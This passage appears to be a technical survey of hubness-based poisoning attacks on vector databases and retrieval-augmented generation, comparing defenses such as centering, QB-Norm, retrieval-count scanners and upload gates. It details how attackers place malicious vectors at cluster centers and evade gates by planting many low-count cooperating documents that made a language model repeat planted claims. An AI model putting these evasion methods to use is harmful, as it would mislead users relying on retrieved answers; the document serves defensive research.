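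Their theorem gives conditions under which the center's advantage is nearly certain. It assumes n vectors drawn independently from a Gaussian distribution. Let m₁ be the total variance over all dimensions, m₂ the sum of the squared variances along the distribution's main axes, and L the largest of those variances. A vector's squared distance is then about m₁ to the centroid and about 2m₁ to another vector. For a failure probability δ, the condition is

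2(m₁ − 2√(m₂t₂)) > (1 − 1/n)(m₁ + 2√(m₂t₁) + 2Lt₁)

where t₁ = ln(2/δ) and t₂ = ln(2(n − 1)/δ). The left side is a low estimate of the squared distance to the nearest other vector, and the right side a high estimate of the squared distance to the centroid. If the inequality holds, the centroid is closer to a given vector than every other stored vector is, with probability at least 1 − δ.

This condition requires the data to vary in enough dimensions that n vectors leave the space mostly empty, with no single direction accounting for too much of the variation. The first requirement grows only with the logarithm of n, so a bigger database offers little protection. Li and colleagues checked the condition for a million vectors with 768 dimensions, using variances estimated from real embeddings, and got 1.830 on the left side of the inequality and 1.697 on the right. They give δ as 0.1, but their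 logarithms match 0.05. With the same variances, the inequality would hold up to about 170 million vectors.

Real text doesn't follow a single Gaussian. Passages on the same subject lie close together, so a passage often has a neighbor nearer than the global centroid. In databases of 100,000 HotpotQA passages, the global centroid was the nearest vector for only 39 to 66 percent of passages, depending on the encoder, so the theorem's guarantee of 95 percent doesn't carry over. When Li and colleagues used the centroids of small clusters instead, the share stayed above 84 percent in plain distance and 74 percent in cosine distance, and the results for queries were nearly the same. The attack therefore depends on clusters, and a correction has to deal with cluster centers as well as the global one.

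The number of dimensions matters, as the theorem predicts. On three older collections with 96 to 128 dimensions, the malicious share was only 11 to 26 percent, though they also differ from modern text embeddings in other ways.

### What centering does to a central vector

Centered L2 normalization subtracts the average of the stored vectors, μ, from each vector and rescales the result to length 1:

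x′ = (x − μ) / ‖x − μ‖

Wang, Chao and colleagues (2019) used it in *SimpleShot* to classify images from a few labeled examples.

Centering removes everything from a malicious vector at the global center except its small random shift. Rescaling stretches this remainder to full length, but it points in a random direction, which in 768 dimensions is nearly at right angles to any query, so the vector stops being a hub.

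After centering, a malicious vector at a cluster center keeps the difference between the cluster's average and the whole collection's average, which represents the cluster's subject. After rescaling, the vector still points at the middle of the cluster and may still outrank genuine passages.

A constructed example shows when it does. Suppose each embedding has length 1 and consists of three perpendicular parts: one shared by the whole collection, one shared by texts on the same subject, and one of its own. The first part accounts for 35 percent of the squared length. This matches BGE-base, another of the encoders under attack, whose average embedding has length 0.59 according to *Correcting Mean Bias in Text Embeddings* (Ren, Sun and Liang, 2025). The subject's part accounts for 10 percent in a loose cluster and 25 percent in a tight one. The user's query and a genuine passage on the same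 subject have 35 percent of their own parts in common.

| Similarity to the user's query | Loose cluster, before centering | Loose cluster, after | Tight cluster, before centering | Tight cluster, after |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Genuine passage | 0.64 | 0.45 | 0.74 | 0.60 |
| Malicious vector at the cluster center | 0.67 | 0.39 | 0.77 | 0.62 |
| Malicious vector at the global center | 0.59 | about 0 | 0.59 | about 0 |

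Centering defeats a malicious vector placed at the center of the loose cluster, but not one at the center of the tight cluster. Before centering, much of the vector's advantage came from the component that all text embeddings share, which centering removes. In the tight cluster, the texts' common subject alone gives the vector enough of an advantage to survive centering.

Centering is related to the corrections that subtract a popularity penalty. Before any rescaling, the dot product of a centered query with an item x is

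(q − μ) · x = q · x − μ · x

and μ · x is the item's average similarity to the whole collection. It is the penalty of nearest neighbor normalization with α = 1, the stored passages as the bank, and an average over all of them. As with other penalties that average over a whole bank, popularity within one small subject hardly affects it. Rescaling then helps the attacker a little, because a cluster center is a short vector and gains more from being stretched than a genuine passage does.

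Centering has a similar limit with natural hubs. Hara, Suzuki and colleagues (2015) found in *Localized Centering* that centering reduces the hubness caused by high dimensionality but not the hubness that appears in large samples. They proposed a localized form of centering that reduces both. It seems an obvious candidate for defending against malicious vectors at cluster centers, but Li and colleagues did not try it.

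### Z-scores and noHub

Z-score normalization subtracts a mean and divides by a standard deviation. Fei, Gao and colleagues (2021) proposed it to reduce hubness in image classification in *Z-Score Normalization, Hubness, and Few-Shot Learning*. It can be applied in two ways, which affect a central vector very differently.

Li and colleagues describe the per-dimension version, which uses each dimension's mean and standard deviation across the data. This includes centering, so a vector at the global center would be left with only its random shift. A vector at a cluster center would still represent that cluster's subject, but with some dimensions stretched and others shrunk.

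*Hubs and Hyperspheres* (2023) instead computes the correction from each vector's own coordinates, subtracting their mean and dividing by their standard deviation. Each vector's coordinates then sum to zero, and its length is √768 for Contriever, which uses 768 coordinates. But the average of the whole collection may still be nonzero, so malicious vectors at the global center and at cluster centers stay roughly as central as they were.

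*Hubs and Hyperspheres* itself introduces the third correction, noHub. NoHub replaces every item's position with a new one on the surface of a sphere, calculating all the new positions together. The optimization balances keeping items near their original neighbors with spreading all items evenly over the sphere. If the spread were perfectly even, an attacker would have no center to occupy.

noHub should push a vector at the global center somewhere arbitrary, because it has no particular neighbors, but a vector at a cluster center should stay there because it has strong ties to its cluster. The method was designed for classifying a fixed batch of images, all available at once. A search engine receives new queries continually, and noHub has no simple formula for placing them among items it has already arranged.

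### How much of the attack each correction stops

Li and colleagues tested the three corrections with Contriever and exact search. The table gives the malicious share of top-ten places and the recall, both in percent. The first row shows results for the undefended system from the April version.

| Correction | Malicious share, HotpotQA | Malicious share, MS MARCO | Malicious share, NQ | Recall, HotpotQA | Recall, MS MARCO | Recall, NQ |
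|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 93.7 | 80.5 | 83.2 | 100 | 100 | 100 |
| Z-score | 83.1 | 65.4 | 68.7 | 85.8 | 89.7 | 87.5 |
| Centered L2 | 1.7 | 12.3 | 10.0 | 58.7 | 76.7 | 66.8 |
| noHub | 0.7 | 13.9 | 47.3 | 5.5 | 11.4 | 10.4 |

Centering removes most of the attack, while z-scores remove little of it. NoHub ruins the search results and still leaves the attacker with nearly half the search result positions on NQ.

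The October revision reports undefended shares of 77 percent on HotpotQA, 55 percent on MS MARCO and 53 percent on NQ after a change in the experimental setup, but its figures for the corrections are identical to April's. The defended figures evidently belong with April's undefended ones, and compared with those, z-scores lower the malicious share by 11 to 15 points, to 83, 65 and 69 percent. Comparing them with October's undefended shares makes z-scores appear to strengthen the attack. How well any of the three corrections would do in the new setup is unknown.

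The z-score results also suggest that the test calculated z-scores within each vector, not per dimension. Calculating them per dimension would have included centering, so the malicious share should have fallen to roughly the 2 to 12 percent seen with centering, but it dropped only slightly. If so, the test provides little evidence about per-dimension z-scores.

Centering's remaining failures are consistent with the example above, in which malicious vectors survive only in tight clusters. Li and colleagues don't break down the results by cluster, so this explanation is a guess. The results with the defense in place come from the attack on stored vectors and don't cover the newer variant built from public questions.

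That variant may be harder to stop with centering. Question vectors share an offset from the passage vectors, and a malicious vector at the center of a cluster of questions includes that offset. If the operator subtracts the passages' average from both sides, the offset remains in the user's query and the malicious vector but not in the genuine passages, so the attacker keeps an advantage. Subtracting the questions' average from each query instead should remove most of that advantage.

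### What recall measures here

In this table, Li and colleagues use "recall" in an unusual sense, to mean the share of the uncorrected, unattacked system's top ten results that a corrected system also returns. They treat those ten results as the right answers, so the uncorrected system scores 100 percent by definition, however good or bad its results are. A correction loses recall even when it replaces an irrelevant natural hub with a useful passage.

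Centering's 59 to 77 percent therefore means it changes between a quarter and two fifths of the results. Other evidence suggests the new results may not be worse. Ren and colleagues applied the same operation, subtracting the average and rescaling, to five text encoders and scored them on several hundred benchmark tasks with known answers. Average scores rose by 0.03 to 0.59 percentage points. They also tested a similar correction on 38 encoders, removing only the part of each embedding that points along the average. By their statistical threshold, retrieval improved for 22 encoders, got worse for four and showed no clear change for 12.

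This evidence makes a severe loss of quality from centering unlikely, but it is indirect. Ren and colleagues chose mostly encoders with a large average embedding, which stand to gain most from centering, and they estimated that average from Wikipedia sentences rather than from the database being searched. Their average scores for the five encoders also mix retrieval with other tasks. A direct test would be easy to run because HotpotQA, MS MARCO and NQ all come with known answers.

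The same argument doesn't work for noHub. Its recall of 5 to 11 percent means it replaces about nine in ten of the original results, which can't have been that bad. Evening out text embeddings can also go too far, because some of the unevenness that an attacker exploits carries meaning. Ren and colleagues found that full whitening, which makes the variance equal in all directions, lowered the average score of each of the five encoders by 0.64 to 5.18 points.

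The recall figures must also have been measured on databases without malicious vectors, because with z-scores on HotpotQA the attacker holds 83.1 percent of the places. A search under attack could therefore return at most 17 percent of the original results, far below the 85.8 percent in the table. Multiplying each recall by the share of places left to genuine passages gives a fairer comparison for a database under attack. With centering, the result is roughly 58 percent on HotpotQA, 67 percent on MS MARCO and 60 percent on NQ, compared with measured figures of 6, 20 and 17 percent without a defense. Even by this strict measure, centering would greatly help an operator under attack, but one who isn't under attack would first want to know whether the changed results are any worse.

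### Whether a query-based correction would do better

Li and colleagues did not test inverted softmax, CSLS, mutual proximity or QB-Norm. Their other defense, a filter that deletes vectors retrieved unusually often, doesn't rescale scores. The study therefore doesn't establish whether a query bank would protect a text database, and the rest of this section is inference from the formulas.

A query bank should work better here than it did against concept-specific images. In ImageBind, unrelated captions and images are almost at right angles, so a hub aimed at one subject could be far from the bank's queries on other subjects. Text embeddings, by contrast, all share a large common part. A malicious vector at a cluster center contains proportionally more of that part than a genuine passage does, which brings it closer to every query. In the constructed example, a center in a loose cluster has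 a similarity of 0.52 to questions on other subjects, compared with 0.35 for a genuine passage, so the difference would show up even in a bank with no questions on the attacker's subject.

The bank would also usually have such questions. With 100 clusters, an average subject makes up about 1 percent of the collection, so a bank of 1,000 questions spread in the same way would hold about ten on each subject. The next table applies two corrections to the earlier example under these assumptions, with β = 20 for the inverted softmax and K = 10 for CSLS. Scores are similarity minus penalty, and the inverted softmax averages over the bank instead of summing, which doesn't change the order.

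| Corrected score | Inverted softmax, loose cluster | Inverted softmax, tight cluster | CSLS, loose cluster | CSLS, tight cluster |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Genuine passage | 0.289 | 0.345 | 0.418 | 0.440 |
| Malicious vector at the cluster center | 0.141 | 0.223 | 0.335 | 0.387 |

Both corrections rank the genuine passage first, even in the tight cluster, where centering failed. The inverted softmax leaves the wider margin. The CSLS result is more fragile because it depends on the example's assumption that the genuine passage has no close matches in the bank. In the loose cluster, if the passage's average similarity to its ten nearest bank questions rose from 0.45 to above 0.61, the malicious vector would rank first again.

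QB-Norm's default rule could miss malicious vectors, since each cluster center holds about ten nearly identical ones. If the bank has ten questions on the subject and the ten vectors are equally likely to rank first for each, any one vector has about a 35 percent chance of never ranking first and so staying out of the activation set. If that vector then ranks first for a user's question, the whole list of malicious results goes through uncorrected. A bank of 5,000 questions would cut the 35 percent chance to about half a percent, and adding the top ten results for each bank question to the activation set should have a similar effect.

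Mutual proximity should help for the same reason as in the music recommender, though small differences in rank could decide many searches, as in the earlier image example.

An operator would still need a bank of questions that resembles what users ask. The finding behind the newest version of the attack suggests that public datasets could supply one. If their questions are close enough to real users' questions to guide an attacker, they should also be close enough to expose the vectors the attacker inserts.

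## Counting retrievals to find and block hubs

An operator can count how many queries in a bank retrieve each item, then inspect, delete or refuse the items with the highest counts, instead of keeping them and lowering their scores. A deleted hub can't outrank anything, so the operator doesn't need to find a penalty large enough to cancel its lead. But mistakes do more harm, because a wrongly deleted item disappears from every search. Three systems published in 2026 work this way. One scans a finished database, one checks documents as they arrive, and one filters out suspicious vectors before the database goes into use.

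### A scanner for stored items

Cisco released Adversarial Hubness Detector, an open-source scanner for vector databases, in February 2026. In Cisco's tests it ran 10,000 sample queries, counted how often each item appeared in the top 20 and ranked the items by a combined risk score. The hit count enters this score as a robust z-score, which in its usual form is

z = (h − median) / (1.4826 × MAD)

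Here h is an item's hit count, and the median is the median hit count across all items. MAD, the median absolute deviation, is the median distance of the items' counts from that median. The factor 1.4826 makes z comparable to a number of standard deviations.

Chang, Habler and Narajala, who announced the tool, explain that extreme values distort an ordinary average. If a tenth of the items were hubs with equally high counts, their ordinary z-scores could never exceed 3, however high the counts, because the hubs would also raise the standard deviation, though they would barely change the median.

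A second measure, cluster spread, is high when an item's hits come from many subjects. The scanner sorts the queries into C clusters and calculates the share p of the item's hits that comes from each. Cluster spread is the normalized entropy of these shares, −Σ p log p / log C, which is 0 if all the hits come from one cluster and 1 if they are evenly spread. A third measure, stability, compares an item's hits before and after the scanner adds random noise to the queries. An ordinary document should lose hits as the noise moves queries toward other subjects, while a hub that is close to everything should keep them.

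Cisco's team tested the scanner on collections of about 5,000 items. They planted universal hubs, which they made by maximizing a vector's total similarity to 200 queries. They planted the vectors directly, without needing a real image or text that would produce them. The alert budget is the share of items that someone reviews.

| Collection | Planted hubs | Alert budget | Items reviewed | Hubs found |
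|---|---|---|---|---|
| Food-101 (photographs of food) | 10 | 0.2% | 10 | 9 |
| Food-101 | 10 | 0.4% | 20 | 10 |
| MS COCO | 10 | 0.2% | 10 | 9 |
| MS COCO | 10 | 0.4% | 20 | 10 |
| FiQA (financial texts) | 5 | 0.1% | 5 | 5 |

At the 0.2 percent budget on Food-101, the number of reviews equals the number of hubs, which is ten. The complete scanner found nine hubs, so one ordinary item ranked above the hub it missed. Hit counts alone found eight hubs, and adding cluster spread found all ten, so the scanner's other measures did not improve detection in this test.

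The stability measure is harder to interpret. In a separate test, hubs made by optimization lost less than 4 percent of their hits under noise, while hubs made by averaging document embeddings lost up to 68 percent. The scanner treats high stability as a warning sign, so on this measure the averaged hubs look like ordinary documents. A reviewer would have to notice their unusual combination of a high count and low stability. The noise was also extreme: with a standard deviation of 0.15 in each of 512 dimensions, it is more than three times as long as the query.

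Hit counts separated hubs from ordinary items perfectly when hubs made up at most 2 percent of the collection. At 10 percent, the AUC (the chance that a random hub scores higher than a random ordinary item) fell to 0.92 on average and to 0.76 on a collection of computer code. One likely reason is that hubs displace each other from the same 20 places, so some get few hits.

### What a scan of a million passages looks like

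Cisco's team also ran the scanner on a million MS MARCO passages with no planted hubs to see how many harmless items it would flag. Only one passage in a thousand scored above 5.0, and none reached 10. The planted hubs in the earlier tests had scored between 13 and 17, so the team suggests investigating anything above 10.

This threshold is uncertain because the hub scores come from collections 200 times smaller. If the large scan also used 10,000 queries, they returned only 200,000 results in total, so at least 800,000 of the million passages had no hits. The median and the MAD would then both be zero, and the formula would divide by zero. In that case the scanner must scale the scores some other way, and hubs planted among a million passages might not score between 13 and 17.

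A budget of 0.1 percent also means reviewing 1,000 documents in a collection of one million. Chang and colleagues recommend scanning flagged documents for malicious content, which could automate most of the review.

### A gate at the point of upload

A hub uploaded just after a scan can do harm until the next one. An admission gate closes this window by checking each document before it enters the database. Pathak and Sharma (2026), in *Coverage Is Not Containment*, set out the rule for a gate that they had first tested in June 2026. The operator keeps n sample queries q₁, …, qₙ, called sentinels, and records the similarity τᵢ between each sentinel and its tenth-best document. A new document d with embedding E(d) gets the score

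h(d) = |{i : E(d) · qᵢ > τᵢ}| / n

A document's score is the share of sentinels whose top ten it would enter. The gate blocks the document if its score reaches a threshold θ, which the operator sets so that about 1 percent of known harmless documents score that high.

The June tests used 5,571 sentinels and 100,000 documents, mostly on finance and biomedicine. The sentinels' lists have 55,710 places in total, so a document appears in 0.56 lists on average. The threshold was four lists, or about 0.07 percent of them, which is about seven times the average.

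The gate caught every universal hub. Concept-specific hubs were a harder test, because the attacker could make them less effective in exchange for making them harder to detect. The attack's objective rewarded similarity to queries on the chosen subject and penalized similarity to all other queries, with the penalty weighted by λ. The attacker's queries and the sentinels didn't overlap.

| λ | Share of sentinels with the hub in their top ten | Approximate number of sentinels | Share of targeted queries that retrieve the hub | Share of hubs caught |
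|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 21.1% | 1,175 | 93% | 100% |
| 2 | 6.6% | 368 | 59% | 100% |
| 4 | 1.1% | 61 | 25% | 92.5% |
| 8 | 0.0% | under 3 | 7% | 35.5% |
| 16 | 0.0% | under 3 | 0% | 0% |

At λ = 2, the main test setting, the average hub entered about 90 times as many sentinel lists as the threshold allows. λ = 8 was the only setting at which most hubs escaped, and there they reached just 7 percent of their target queries. The study counts a hub as effective if it reaches at least 20 percent, and the gate caught at least 92.5 percent of effective hubs at every setting. However, reaching 7 percent of the searches on a popular subject might still be enough for a spammer.

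The gate caught a smaller share of hubs when they had to be real text. The June study made these hubs with HotFlip, which swaps words or word fragments one at a time to steer a text's embedding. The gate caught an average of 91 percent of them over five runs, with a low of 79 percent. Detection also varied by encoder. At the main setting, the gate caught every concept-specific vector on four encoders but only 58 percent on E5-large.

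Comparing a document with all the sentinels takes about 0.18 milliseconds regardless of database size, and the whole gate procedure increased the median time for adding a document by 3.1 percent. The operator has to keep the τᵢ values current, since each new document can raise a few of them.

### Natural hubs as false alarms

The gate refused about 1 percent of ordinary documents but 86 percent of natural hubs. In a second collection of general web text, it refused 94 percent of natural hubs. A high retrieval count doesn't show whether an attacker planted the page or many queries retrieve it for innocent reasons.

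Some natural hubs should be removed. Pathak (2026), in *Coverage Is Not Redundancy*, gives the example of a general troubleshooting page that amounts to asking whether the user has tried restarting the device, and that comes up for nearly every question about a product. Other hubs are good overviews of a subject and the best answer to many of the questions that retrieve them. A correction would lower an overview's scores but could still return it for the questions it fits best, while a gate that blocks it would remove it from those results too.

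If only one upload in 10,000 is malicious, even the 1 percent rate means the gate will stop about 100 harmless documents for every attack it catches. It is therefore better suited to selecting documents for review than to banning them automatically. Pathak and Sharma suggest also considering who supplied a document and whether the operator trusts them. This would let through a natural hub from a known author without weakening the check on strangers.

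### Whether to check each subject separately

Cisco's scanner can run separately on the queries for each subject, which Chang and colleagues present as the way to catch attackers who aim a hub at a single subject to avoid notice. But Pathak and Sharma tried the same idea in their gate and found that it added nothing.

Cisco's test included 10 targeted hubs and 15 harmless items that all kinds of queries often retrieved. When only ten items could be reviewed, the scan of the whole collection found none of the targeted hubs, because harmless items filled all ten places. When the scan used only queries on the targeted subject, it found all 10 hubs.

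The failure had more to do with the limit on alerts than with the hit counts. The overall scan had an AUC of 0.995, so in a collection of about 5,000 items, roughly 25 ordinary items ranked above each targeted hub on average. Reviewing about 1 percent of the collection would probably have found most of the hubs. A gate avoids this problem because it uses a threshold instead of a fixed number of alerts, so flagging one popular document doesn't keep it from flagging another.

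Pathak and Sharma's June tests support this reading. They tested a hit-count detector, based on Cisco's, on their own data. Its overall scan found every concept-specific hub within a 0.4 percent budget. The subject-level version also found them all, but separated hubs from other documents by only about half as much.

They explain this geometrically. Text embeddings lie in a narrow cone, so a hub that dominates one subject is also closer than usual to queries on other subjects, and sentinels outside its subject can expose it. This agrees with the earlier calculation for malicious vectors at cluster centers.

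The results across encoders don't closely fit the argument that hubs are easier to detect when subject centers align with the center of the whole collection, though. Pathak and Sharma measured this alignment for five encoders. MiniLM had the weakest, with a cosine of 0.47, yet the gate caught every hub at the main setting. E5-large had the strongest, at 0.96, but the gate caught only 58 percent of its hubs.

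Subject-level gates also had drawbacks. With MiniLM, they refused 33 percent of a set of ordinary documents. Against hubs written as text, they caught 85 percent on average, compared with 91 percent for the single gate. Scanning by subject also increases the number of items to review. In Cisco's MS COCO test, scanning each of the 40 subjects with a budget of ten items per subject could produce up to 400 alerts, or 8 percent of the collection.

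The exception is a narrow subject with few queries. The June tests included TREC-COVID, a collection of Covid-19 research papers with only 50 queries. A hub could be effective there and still enter too few sentinel lists to reach the threshold. The subject-level gate, which divides the existing sentinels by subject, did even worse than the single gate. Genuine papers on a narrow subject also appear in a large share of its few lists, so the hub doesn't stand out. Adding sentinels on the subject would help with both problems.

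### Why a count can catch hubs that QB-Norm lets through

Zhang and colleagues found that QB-Norm barely weakened concept-specific hubs, but the gate caught nearly all the effective ones in its main tests. One reason is that the gate can catch a hub when a smaller share of queries is on the hub's subject. In the earlier worked example, the inverted softmax demoted a hub only if about 0.25 percent of the bank was on its subject, while the gate's threshold is about 0.07 percent of the sentinels. The average cluster in Zhang and colleagues' attack makes up 0.1 percent of all queries, which is above the gate's threshold but below the inverted softmax's.

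The other reason is that deletion works however far the hub's similarity exceeds that of the correct result.

The two thresholds aren't directly comparable, however, because the databases differ in size. In a gallery of 5,000 images, the average image is in the top ten for 0.2 percent of queries, so a threshold of 0.07 percent would block most of the gallery. Nobody has tested a gate on these images, but a threshold that was again seven times the average would be about 1.4 percent. The cluster-based hubs came up in the top ten for 18.4 percent of unrelated captions, so the gate would catch them easily. The word-based hubs came up for only 0.7 percent and would probably get through, unless the targeted word was common enough to add many more hits.

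Hubs are also easier for the gate to detect with text encoders. Pathak and Sharma's concept-specific hubs, made with no attempt at stealth, entered 21.1 percent of sentinel lists in a database of 100,000 documents. The cluster-based image hubs entered a slightly smaller share, even though they competed with only a twentieth as many items.

Pathak compared the methods using the BGE-large text encoder. The hub was at the center of a set of biomedical questions, a subject new to the database. The defenses received new questions only as users asked them. The count test, with a stricter threshold of 14 sentinels chosen for a false alarm rate of 0.1 percent, removed the hub after 17 questions had retrieved it. QB-Norm returned the hub for 42 questions and nearest neighbor normalization returned it for 43, and neither kept it out of the results permanently.

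According to Pathak, the hub keeps its rank after a correction because the correction also penalizes the genuine documents around it. The hub and these documents are all close to the same new questions, so their penalties rise together. A count test avoids this problem because it removes only the hub.

The comparison also tested the corrections at reduced strength. To match the count test's false alarm rate, Pathak allowed them to change the first result in at most one of every 1,000 ordinary searches. Corrections improve retrieval by changing first results, so this limit rules out most of their normal effect. Under it, nearest neighbor normalization used α = 0.35, less than half the value that usually works best with a well-matched bank. The result therefore shows that a count test can remove this hub with very little disturbance to other searches, but not how well corrections would work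 at full strength.

### Subjects that are new to the database

New subjects are a problem for sentinels just as they are for query banks. Pathak derived a lower limit on how many questions will retrieve the hub before the operator can remove it:

E ≥ m + ⌈(τ − c) / r⌉

Here m is the number of questions it takes to recognize the new subject, τ is the number of hits needed for removal, c is the number of hits the hub already has, and r is the most hits one new sentinel can add. For the biomedical hub, m was 5, τ was 14, c was 2 and r was 1, which gives the 17 questions above. When Pathak treated each of four subjects in turn as the new one, the average ranged from 14.9 to 17.2 questions. The formula assumes that every early question retrieves the hub, and the figures below 17 come mostly from subjects where some early questions didn't retrieve it.

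Faster computers can't reduce this number, because the operator has to wait for users to ask questions. An operator could try to avoid the wait by having a language model write likely questions about each new subject. Pathak rules this out by assuming that new sentinels can be added only where a real query has appeared.

The operator can also stop adding sentinels too early. A monitoring program that looks only for uncovered subjects will stop after one sentinel, since the subject then counts as covered. In Pathak's test, this left the hub with 3 of the required 14 hits, and it was still being retrieved when the test ended after 1,000 questions.

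Fast search indexes can also make the count less reliable. Large databases usually rely on approximate search, which skips most comparisons and misses some true nearest neighbors. On 8.8 million MS MARCO passages, one common type of index found 47 percent of the true neighbors at its fastest setting, and the gate removed the hub in only a quarter of the runs. With another type, which found 46 percent, the gate never removed the hub. Comparing each document directly with the sentinels avoids the problem and takes less than 0.1 percent of the time needed to add the document to the index.

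The threat shrinks as the database gains documents on the topics its users search for. When it holds few genuine biomedical documents, the hub's similarity score is 0.09 above that of the tenth result. Once all of them are present, the hub's score is 0.02 below, and it drops out of most top-ten lists even without a defense.

### Where the sample queries come from

The results of Li and colleagues show how much depends on the choice of sample queries. Their filter for text databases uses stored passages in place of questions:

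1. Sort the stored vectors into clusters.
2. Pick 0.1 percent of each cluster, and at least one vector, as probes.
3. Find the nearest neighbors of every probe, and count how many probes retrieve each vector.
4. Take the median of these counts, leaving out vectors with no hits.
5. Delete every vector whose count is more than twice the median.

Leaving out the zeros avoids the problem Cisco's formula has in large databases. With so few probes, the median may well be 1, and then three hits are enough for deletion.

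Li and colleagues tested the filter on both versions of their attack. One version places malicious vectors at the centers of clusters of stored passages, and the other uses clusters of public questions. The table gives the percentage of top-ten results that were malicious. The last column is the share of the original results that remained after filtering.

| Collection | Passage-based attack, before | After | Question-based attack, before | After | Original results kept |
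|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| HotpotQA | 77.0 | 7.1 | 93.4 | 91.9 | 96.3 |
| MS MARCO | 54.9 | 1.5 | 39.0 | 17.4 | 94.6 |
| NQ | 52.9 | 1.6 | 81.5 | 68.1 | 94.5 |

The filter stops most of the passage-based attack and changes only about 4 to 6 percent of the original results, presumably because it deletes some natural hubs along with the malicious vectors. Centering changed several times as many. The filter is fast with approximate indexes, which took between 0.6 and 17 seconds to find the probes' neighbors. An exact search took from about half an hour to seven hours.

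The filter is nearly useless against the question-based attack on HotpotQA and weak against it on NQ. Probes drawn from passages rarely retrieve vectors placed among questions, because question and passage vectors are offset from each other. SeCon-RAG, another filter in the study, flags vectors that are too close to the center of a passage cluster, and it failed for the same reason. On HotpotQA, it flagged 98.3 percent of the malicious vectors in the passage-based attack but only 13.5 percent in the question-based one.

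The obvious remedy is to use questions as probes. Pathak and Sharma's gate uses real queries as sentinels, so it should be much more likely to detect this attack, though nobody has tested it. Cisco's scanner may share the filter's weakness, because its sample queries in the tests were half stored documents and half cluster centers. The scanner also reduces the scores of large groups of near-duplicates, which are often harmless boilerplate. Li and colleagues' attack can place many nearly identical vectors at each center, so this adjustment could help the attack avoid detection.

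Even with better probes, all three systems can miss groups of documents, because they look mainly for single items with unusually high counts. Several documents can each stay below the threshold and together fill the results for one question. Pathak and Sharma found that their own gate admits such groups. *Poisoning the Neighborhood* (2026) describes an attack that plants cooperating documents on one topic, and detection rules based on hubness flagged none of them. Corrections that penalize popularity would probably do little against such documents either, since no single one has to be popular.

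## What an attacker who knows the correction can still do

Zhang and colleagues made their hubs without accounting for QB-Norm. An attacker who plans for the correction could do better, but the inverted softmax sets a limit that optimization cannot exceed. That limit holds only under certain conditions, and an attacker can get around the correction when they are not met.

### A limit for every possible item

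For a given item, the denominator of the inverted softmax is the sum of the numerators for all the bank queries, so the item's scores over the whole bank add up to exactly 1. If the item scores at least t on m bank queries, those scores alone add up to at least m · t. The total can't exceed 1, so

m ≤ 1/t

An item's scores across the query bank sum to 1, so it can score 0.3 or more on at most three bank queries. This holds for any embedding, any encoder and any value of β. Pan and colleagues proved a related result about tables of scores in which every item has the same total. Among these tables, the inverted softmax gives the one that maximizes similarity plus an entropy term, which keeps the scores from concentrating in a few cells.

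How much protection this gives depends on the score an item needs to win. In the earlier example, with a bank of 1,000 queries and β = 20, the true match scored 0.37. A hub could reach that score on at most two bank queries. If the bank held five captions of the true match, each with a similarity of 0.31, the match's score on each would fall to 0.13, and a hub could reach that score on up to seven queries.

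The limit applies to scores, not ranks. Some queries have no good answer in the gallery, and even the best image may score little more than the average of 0.001. A hub could score 0.002 on as many as 500 of the 1,000 bank queries and rank first for those where every other image scores lower, though the results it displaced there would have little value.

CSLS has no comparable limit, because it leaves a universal hub half of its similarity however large the bank is.

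### From bank queries to users' queries

Most user queries aren't in the bank, and an item's score for those queries can exceed 1. A slightly weaker version of the limit still holds if the bank and the users' queries are random samples from the same population and the attacker made the item without knowing which queries are in the bank.

To see why, add the user's query to the N bank queries for a moment. Let x be its exponentiated similarity to the item, and D the item's sum over the original bank. The item's score is x/D, and this is at least t exactly when x/(x + D) is at least t/(1 + t). The N + 1 shares of this kind add up to 1, so at most (1 + t)/t queries can have one that large. The user's query is equally likely to be any of the N + 1, which gives

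chance of a score of at least t ≤ (1 + t) / (t · (N + 1))

With t = 0.3 and N = 1,000, at most four of the 1,001 queries (0.4 percent) qualify. A larger bank doesn't help much, because the scores of genuine matches shrink as the bank grows.

The 0.4 percent limit is a share of all searches, which explains the split in the QB-Norm results. A universal hub has to win far more searches than that. But the average cluster in the cluster-based attack holds only 0.1 percent of the captions, so a hub can win every search on its subject and stay well below the limit.

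An attacker who knows the bank's contents can do even better by choosing queries that users type but the bank lacks. An operator who uses a public collection of captions as the bank reveals those contents.

### Subjects that the bank barely covers

This weakness has the most experimental support. Cluster-based hubs still ranked first for nearly all the same queries after QB-Norm was applied, and so did hubs about subjects missing from the query bank.

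Pathak tested whether updating the bank helps when a subject is new. Under both QB-Norm and nearest neighbor normalization, adding new questions as users asked them prevented only two retrievals of the biomedical hub described earlier, compared with a fixed bank. When each of four subjects in turn was the new one, the hubs came up for 41 to 62 questions under QB-Norm and 45 to 73 under nearest neighbor normalization, even with updated banks. In these tests, Pathak ran both corrections at reduced strength but also didn't tune the hubs to evade them.

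Such gaps seem to open more with news events than with ordinary changes in what people look for. Pathak used monthly records of the Wikipedia pages people visited as a stand-in for queries. Between late 2019 and the spring of 2020, when Covid-19 spread, five subjects appeared that the older queries covered too thinly to expose a hub, while none appeared over six consecutive months of 2023. He measured coverage by counting hits, so these results are only a rough guide to where the inverted softmax would fail.

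How well existing queries cover a new subject also depends on the encoder. With BGE-large, all four subjects in Pathak's tests were poorly covered when new, but with E5-base, existing queries on other subjects already gave enough hits to expose a hub in each of the four. The angle between these subjects and the established queries is only about half as large with E5-base as with BGE-large.

There is also evidence that text encoders give attackers few ways to evade the correction. In *When Global Gating Is Enough*, which introduced their gate, Pathak and Sharma (2026) searched directly for an embedding that many queries on one subject would retrieve and few others would, and found none. This agrees with the earlier geometric argument about text embeddings, though that argument applies less well to searching images with text.

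### Many items with a small share each

The limit applies to each item separately. In the worked example, one item can equal the true match's score on two bank queries, so an attacker would need at least 500 items to do so on all 1,000. Without a correction, a single image was enough. The larger number of items matters on a site that reviews every upload, but less in a database that imports records in bulk, like the ones Li and colleagues attacked.

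Taking over the results for one subject is much easier. The correction gives each item a separate total of 1, so an attacker can fill the top ten results with ten near-copies of a successful hub.

Pathak and Sharma evaded their own gate by planting ten documents around a single question, each retrieved too rarely to trigger it. On average, the documents took 9.96 of the top ten places. When the documents were ordinary fluent text with a planted claim, a language model answering from the search results repeated the claim for 88 percent of the targeted questions. *Poisoning the Neighborhood* found that 20 cooperating documents were enough for high coverage in a similar attack on a whole topic.

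Neither study tested a score correction, but the formula suggests one wouldn't help. Pathak and Sharma's documents had a similarity of about 0.98 to their question, while two random questions averaged 0.42 in the same encoder. At β = 20, with the targeted question in a bank of 1,000, such a document would score about 0.99 for that question, close to the maximum. If the question weren't in the bank, the score would be above 70.

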